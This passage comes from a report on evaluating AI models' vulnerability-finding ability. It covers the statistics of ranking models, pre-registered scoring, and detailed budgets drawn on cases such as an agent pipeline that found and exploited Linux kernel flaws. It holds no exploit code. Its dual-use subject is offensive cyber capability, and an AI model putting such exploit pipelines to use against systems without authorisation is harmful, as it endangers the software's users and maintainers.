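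Repeated runs can also change how models rank. Suppose model A finds the same 40% of the flaws every time, while model B has a 20% chance of finding each flaw in any one run. A leads by 40% to 20% after one run, but after five runs B has found about 67% and A still has 40%. B's false alarms also accumulate, so the evaluator should report both the average result of a single run and the combined result of all runs, with the precision of each.

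### How many targets it takes to rank two models

In the test by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws and Opus 5.5 found 74.0%. With 265 targets, that difference is not statistically significant. When both models face the same targets, only those on which exactly one of them succeeds help to separate them. If q is the share of such targets and d is the gap between the models' success rates, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is roughly

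n = 7.84 × q / d²

The constant 7.84 also appears in the earlier comparison of flaws from before and after a training cutoff. That comparison needed two groups of tasks, but here both models attempt the same set.

| Gap | Targets needed if q is 20% | Targets needed if q is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 160 | 310 |
| 20 points | 39 | 78 |

For Opus 5.5 with and without Defending Code, q was 16%. If q were the same for Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5, telling them apart would take about 730 targets. Larger gaps are much easier to establish. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and the reverse happened for only 4, so GPT-6 sol is clearly better on this test.

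These numbers assume that the targets are independent, but flaws in one project tend to resemble each other, and a model that understands V8 badly will miss many V8 flaws at once. In the test by Yang and colleagues, average recall was only 45.2% on V8, which supplied 44 of the 265 targets. If a set has J projects with k flaws each, and ρ is the correlation between results within a project, the set is worth only

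n_eff = J × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent targets. With nine projects, about 29 flaws in each and a ρ of 0.1, the 265 targets are worth about 69. Adding more flaws from the same nine projects could never raise this above J/ρ, or 90. By contrast, if dfbench's 253 examples all come from different projects, its 910 flaws are worth about 720 at the same correlation. The correlation that matters when comparing two models is that of the difference between them, which may be smaller, but the advice is the same: add projects before adding flaws.

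Yang and colleagues partly allowed for this by grouping flaws that came from the same commit. With the resulting 254 groups, they could not distinguish Grok 4.6 from the next three models. An evaluator should also group flaws by project. One way is to draw whole projects at random, with repeats, thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time to see how much it varies. With fewer than about twenty projects, even this estimate is unreliable, so the evaluator should show the result for each project instead.

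### What to fix in advance

Somebody who saw Project Zero's data first could have picked the count that favoured either tool and defended the choice with a plausible reason. The registration described earlier fixes the model, the prompt, the runs and the budget. It should also fix the scoring:

1. One main score, and the comparison it is for. For two models on current software, this could be the number of distinct confirmed flaws per model at a stated budget and limit on findings.
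2. The rule for merging duplicates, and who applies it.
3. What happens to findings that nobody has confirmed or rejected by the scoring date. The evaluator should calculate precision twice, once counting them all as false and once counting them all as real.
4. The severity scale, the people who rate, and any weights.
5. How failed runs and refusals count.
6. The smallest gap that would matter, the number of targets needed to detect it, and the unit (flaw, commit or project) used for the margin of error.
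7. The formula for any estimate of the total, with the rule for deciding that two findings match.

The evaluator can write the scoring program before the test, try it on invented findings and publish its hash with the registration. Writing and trying the program early exposes gaps in the rules before anyone knows whom those gaps would favour.

The final report should also include the counts others need to calculate different scores. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends publishing the numbers of raw candidates, candidates left after merging duplicates, submitted reports, accepted findings and runs, along with the cost of the runs that found nothing. If the evaluator thinks of a better score after seeing the results, the report can include it after the registered score, labelled as a later addition.

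## What such an evaluation would cost

An evaluation needs model runs, targets, experts to check the findings, people to report real flaws, secure machines and an organiser. Companies have published the cost of some of their model runs, but the cost of most of the human work has to be estimated. These estimates assume $150 an hour for a security expert and $200,000 a year for a full-time organiser, including overheads.

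### Model runs

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes a run on the Linux kernel in which an unreleased model validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine, and wrote patches for them. The model calls cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives roughly $1,280 per flaw, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

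Leong (2026) describes the stages in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Scout agents chose parts of the code worth auditing, and analyst agents searched those parts for suspicious logic. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Finally, exploit agents tried to turn the flaws into working attacks against a kernel with modern defences, and drafted patches for people to review.

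The price per flaw depends on which flaws are counted. The triage agents reproduced 1,724 flaws, at about $700 each, but only 948 led to a working attack. According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), people were already publicly discussing a third of these flaws. If those discussions began before the run ended, about 630 of the flaws were unpublished in the sense defined earlier, at about $1,900 each. None of these prices includes the engineers who built the system or the people who review its patches.

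The price of finding a vulnerability can mislead if it leaves out failed runs. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, described earlier, the run that found the 1998 flaw cost Carlini and colleagues under $50, but all thousand or so runs together cost just under $20,000, or about $20 each. Even $20,000 is only a rough estimate of the cost of finding the flaw again. One success in a thousand runs is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the expected cost could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000. This calculation also treats all runs as equal attempts, although Anthropic pointed them at different files.

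The same $20,000 also produced several dozen other findings, so one flaw should not be charged the whole amount. An evaluator should publish the total cost of the search next to the number of confirmed flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 in total. Echo's comparison cost $303 with Mythos and $22 with GLM-5.3, so much cheaper searches are possible, though they are presumably less thorough.

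The AI Cyber Challenge provides cost figures for complete systems, which need ordinary computers for fuzzing as well as language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total for the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 was spent on language models. With seven systems and 53 challenges, the total comes to about $970 per system per challenge. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports that it and the winner, Team Atlanta, spent the most on language models, and that third-placed Theori spent about half as much. Team Atlanta spent $29,400, more than a third of what all seven teams spent on models, so the ranking partly reflects how much of their budgets the teams used.

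DARPA also advertises an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too favourable because the $152 is the cost per success, and a success can be a proof of concept, a patch, a correct verdict on a scanner's report, or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw, whereas a bounty programme normally pays for a flaw once. The figure probably also leaves out the cost of ordinary computers. Dividing the full $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, or more than 330 per system, which is implausible with 63 planted flaws. Dividing the $82,000 by $152 gives a more believable 540. Counting the 54 planted and 18 real flaws first announced, the full cost was about $5,000 per distinct flaw.

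### Targets

CASP pays nothing for its most expensive input, the experimentally determined protein structures. Laboratories solve them for their own research and share them with CASP before publication. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* cites a 2009 estimate of about $70,000 to determine one protein structure. At that price, the 150 or so targets of the 2024 round would have cost $10.5 million. The estimate is old, and a series of similar drug complexes costs much less per structure, but CASP clearly could not afford to commission its own experiments.

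The nearest equivalent in software is a flaw already found for another reason. Heelan was already auditing ksmbd when he used his findings as a quick benchmark for o3, so finding targets took no extra work. Similarly, a company that lends flaws it has fixed in its private code doesn't have to search for new ones, although somebody still has to prepare them for testing.

That preparation can be most of the work. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, each flaw having earned a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. The researchers installed each system and filled its databases. For each flaw, they worked from a bounty report that often left out steps, wrote a program to reproduce the flaw, checked or wrote a patch, and added tests to confirm that the rest of the software still worked. They call this work "heavily labor-intensive", and the paper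 has 34 authors. Coding agents can now do some of it, as they do for SEC-bench Pro.

Bounties give a rough idea of what it would cost to buy flaws instead. In BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex patched 36 of the 40 flaws, for bounties totaling $14,422, or about $400 each. During the work on SEC-bench Pro, the bounty for a single V8 flaw was $20,000. At those prices, 100 flaws would cost between $40,000 and $2 million. But a bounty pays for a report that the maintainers can act on immediately. An evaluator who outbid them to keep a flaw secret would delay the fix, so buying flaws is acceptable only if the maintainers get the report at the same time.

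Prizes are a separate expense. DARPA awarded more than $29 million over the whole challenge, including $8.5 million in the final, because it wanted teams to build systems that did not yet exist. The final's prizes were about 24 times the cost of running the systems. An evaluator who tests models that companies already sell does not need to pay anyone to enter.

### Checking and disclosure

Maintainers would have to read the findings, and they are already overloaded. According to TechSpot (2026), Linux kernel maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day. Assuming each report takes two to four hours, that is 70 to 280 hours of work a week, enough for two to seven full-time people. Linus Torvalds has called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". If OpenAI had sent its 948 flaws to that list one by one, they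 would have equalled three to six months of reports at the current rate.

An evaluator should therefore pay to have reports checked before sending them. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate its reports, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the company may eventually have to relax this requirement because there are so many reports. At $150 an hour, a check that takes longer than about eight and a half hours costs more than OpenAI paid to find a flaw. A working attack can shorten the check considerably, but looking for duplicates and earlier descriptions still takes time.

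The evaluator's accounts will not include maintainers' work unless the evaluator pays for it. If a round produces 500 valid reports and each takes a maintainer four hours to understand and fix, maintainers contribute 2,000 hours, worth $300,000 at the same rate of $150 an hour. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, so a funder who can afford the evaluation should offer to pay for at least some of that time.

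### Organisers and secrecy

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $638,990 to the *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* for the 2024 fiscal year. It had awarded the same amount in 2021, so inflation had reduced the award's value. In 2022, NIH added a one-off $297,890 for a study of how accurate predictions had become since AlphaFold2.

The main award would pay for about three full-time people at the rate assumed here. They register participants, find and manage targets, check submissions, calculate scores, and maintain the software. Two years of funding, the length of a CASP cycle, comes to $1.28 million, or about $8,500 for each of the 150 targets in 2024. OpenAI spent almost as much on model calls in its single Linux run.

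A vulnerability test needs similar staff but more spending on secrecy. CASP can publish its questions, while an evaluator with a private target needs isolated machines, two trusted people to hold the answer key, and either an enclave or a visit to the developer. The extra computing is cheap, since a well-configured enclave runs only a few per cent slower. Most of the expense is in negotiating with the developer and checking the set-up. The budgets below use assumed amounts for both.

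### Three budgets

In each table, inputs in italics come from the evidence above or earlier sections, and the rest are assumptions. The low total adds up all the low estimates and the high total adds up all the high ones, so the real cost will probably be closer to the middle. The budgets assume developers charge normal prices for their models.

#### A quarterly temporal holdout

This test compares five models on 150 newly disclosed flaws, with three runs per flaw. Detecting a 10-point gap between two models takes about 150 flaws if their results differ on a fifth of them. N-Day-Bench's 47 cases a month suggest that enough flaws are available, but the evaluator would have to start with about 650 reports if the share that proved usable was the same as for SEC-bench Pro's V8 reports.

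| Item | Middle estimate, with range of inputs | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model runs | 150 × 5 × 3 runs at *$20* ($5–$50) | $11,250 | $45,000 | $112,500 |
| Building and dating targets | 150 × 4 hours (2–8) × $150 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Checking doubtful grades | 225 runs × 1 hour (0.5–2) × $150 | $16,875 | $33,750 | $67,500 |
| Isolated machines | Lump sum | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
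| Organisers | 1 person (0.5–1.5) for a quarter | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| **Total per quarter** | | **$103,000** | **$229,000** | **$455,000** |

The time spent on each target affects the cost most. If agents could cut that time from four hours to one, the middle estimate would fall to about $161,000. Dropping the search for the earliest public mention would also save money, but that search keeps old answers out of the test. Four rounds a year would cost about $915,000, more than CASP's annual grant.

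#### A round on planted flaws

In this evaluation, experts plant 100 flaws in 20 programs, and five models search each program. The AI Cyber Challenge spent about $1,800 per system on each of the 28 code repositories in its final, so the middle estimate uses $2,000 for each model's search of a program. The high estimate uses the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on FFmpeg.

| Item | Middle estimate, with range of inputs | Low | Middle | High |
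| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model runs | 20 × 5 searches at *$2,000* ($500–*$10,000*) | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Writing and checking flaws | 100 × 30 hours (15–60) × $150 | $225,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| Testing whether they look artificial | 100 pairs × 0.5 hours × 3 experts (1–5) × $150 | $7,500 | $22,500 | $37,500 |
| Checking unlisted findings | 200 (100–400) × 2 hours × $150 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
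| Secrecy | Lump sum | $25,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 |
| Organisers | 2 people (1–3) for six months | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | | **$438,000** | **$1,008,000** | **$2,558,000** |

Writing the flaws is the largest item in the middle estimate. The 30 hours cover designing a flaw, writing its proof of concept and fix, and having another expert check it. If a company lent 100 flaws from its own records and each took eight hours to prepare, this item would drop to $120,000.

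Reusing flaws also saves money. If half of them stay secret and go into the next round, that round needs only 50 new ones and costs $225,000 less. The $75,000 for secrecy is therefore partly an investment in later rounds, and a leak would waste both the money and the flaws. At the high end, model runs replace writing as the largest expense, so the evaluator has to set the search budget before the round.

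#### A sealed round on current software

Three models search the current versions of 20 programs, and the evaluator follows their sealed findings for two years. The searches need to be thorough because nobody has planted flaws for the models to find. The middle estimate uses the FFmpeg price, and the high estimate uses the OpenBSD price. Each model may submit up to 20 findings per program, so the three can submit at most 1,200. The table's figures are based on an assumed 500 distinct real flaws among them.

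| Item | Middle estimate, with range of inputs | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model runs | 20 × 3 searches at *$10,000* ($2,000–*$20,000*) | $120,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Checking findings | 1,200 × 4 hours (2–8) × $150 | $360,000 | $720,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Reporting and follow-up | 500 flaws × 3 hours (1–6) × $150 | $75,000 | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| Prior-art searches | *60* per model × 4 hours (2–8) × $150 | $54,000 | $108,000 | $216,000 |
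| Secure storage | Lump sum | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Organisers | 1.75 person-years (1–2.5) | $200,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$819,000** | **$2,033,000** | **$3,866,000** |

Human checking is the largest item in all three columns, and sealing the findings costs almost nothing. The evaluator could fully check 100 random findings per model and spend half an hour on each of the other 900, which would cost about $248,000 instead of $720,000. The random sample is enough to estimate precision, but any other finding that looks dangerous still needs a full check before it goes to a maintainer, so the actual saving would be smaller.

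Unlike the other tests, this one also improves the software it uses. At the middle estimate, it would cost about $4,100 per real flaw, which is well within the range of bug bounties, so a budget for securing software could reasonably cover part of the bill.

Four holdouts, one planted round and one sealed round in the same year would cost about $4 million at the middle estimates, with a range of $1.7 million to $8.2 million. An evaluator with only $1 million a year should probably start with the quarterly holdouts, because they give regular results and need the least cooperation from developers. A sealed round on a few programs could then provide some evidence about flaws nobody has published.

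### Who could pay and who should run it

Governments paid for both main precedents. NIH supported CASP under one project from 2012 until 31 May 2025, when the funding lapsed at the end of the project period. Google DeepMind then helped with a gift. DARPA's programme had a fixed end date, so it could not fund a permanent test. A government can also have a conflict of interest, because its intelligence services may want to use the flaws before they are fixed. A civilian agency would be a better funder, with a written rule that findings go only to the maintainers.

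AI developers can easily afford these budgets, and several already spend similar amounts on their own searches. But a developer that funds an evaluation in which it competes can influence it without changing any scores. It can favour categories in which its model does well, or stop funding the evaluation after a bad result. John Jumper, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, is on the scientific advisory board of CASP, which tests AlphaFold. Other board members also develop prediction methods, which is hard to avoid in a specialised field.

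CASP has some protection against conflicts of interest because its assessors cannot compete in the categories they judge, and because anyone can compare the predictions with the structures once these are public. Outsiders cannot make that comparison if a test's answer key is secret, so a developer's money would raise more doubt there. The organisers could reduce the conflict by asking every developer in the test for the same contribution, collecting several years' money in advance, and giving none of them a say over targets or judges. Free model use is safer to accept than money for salaries, as long as all developers offer it on the same terms.

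Software vendors have a direct interest in fixing the flaws and are the best source of private targets, but they may object to the evaluator publishing how many flaws a model found in their products. Foundations have less at stake in the results, but a sealed round lasts longer than a one-year grant. In the budget above, half an organiser's time for the last 18 months costs $150,000. The evaluator should set that money aside before the first model runs, or the final score may never be published.

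A mix of public and private support is the most practical arrangement. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* describes the AI Cyber Challenge as a collaboration between the public sector and leading AI companies. For a permanent test, public or foundation money could pay the core staff at a university or non-profit, developers could provide model access, and vendors could lend targets. Staff funding should not depend on any one round, because people who know how to date, seal and grade findings are hard to replace after a lapse in funding.

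### What delay costs

CASP17 opened registration on 31 March 2026 and scheduled its conference to start on 30 November. That timetable suits a field in which methods stay useful for years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and had followed it with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by November, so if Mythos Preview had been tested on CASP's timetable, it would have been three versions behind the latest when the results came out.

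If a model remains current for four months and its score is equally useful throughout, each month of delay loses a quarter of the score's value as a guide to the current model, or about $250,000 for the planted round. Finishing a month earlier would therefore be worth up to that much. The most useful step is to prepare the targets before the model comes out, which is possible when the flaws are planted. The models can then run within days, and only the doubtful findings have to wait for experts.

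A holdout cannot be ready that early because it needs flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. But developers usually release a model some months after the cutoff, and the evaluator can collect flaws in the meantime. Steady quarterly work costs more in salaries than an occasional large round, but it avoids hiring and training a new team for each important model.

A sealed round has to wait for maintainers and other researchers, however much the evaluator spends. Even the six-month score will come too late for most decisions about whether to release or buy the model, so the evaluator should pay experts to check a random sample of the findings within the first few weeks.
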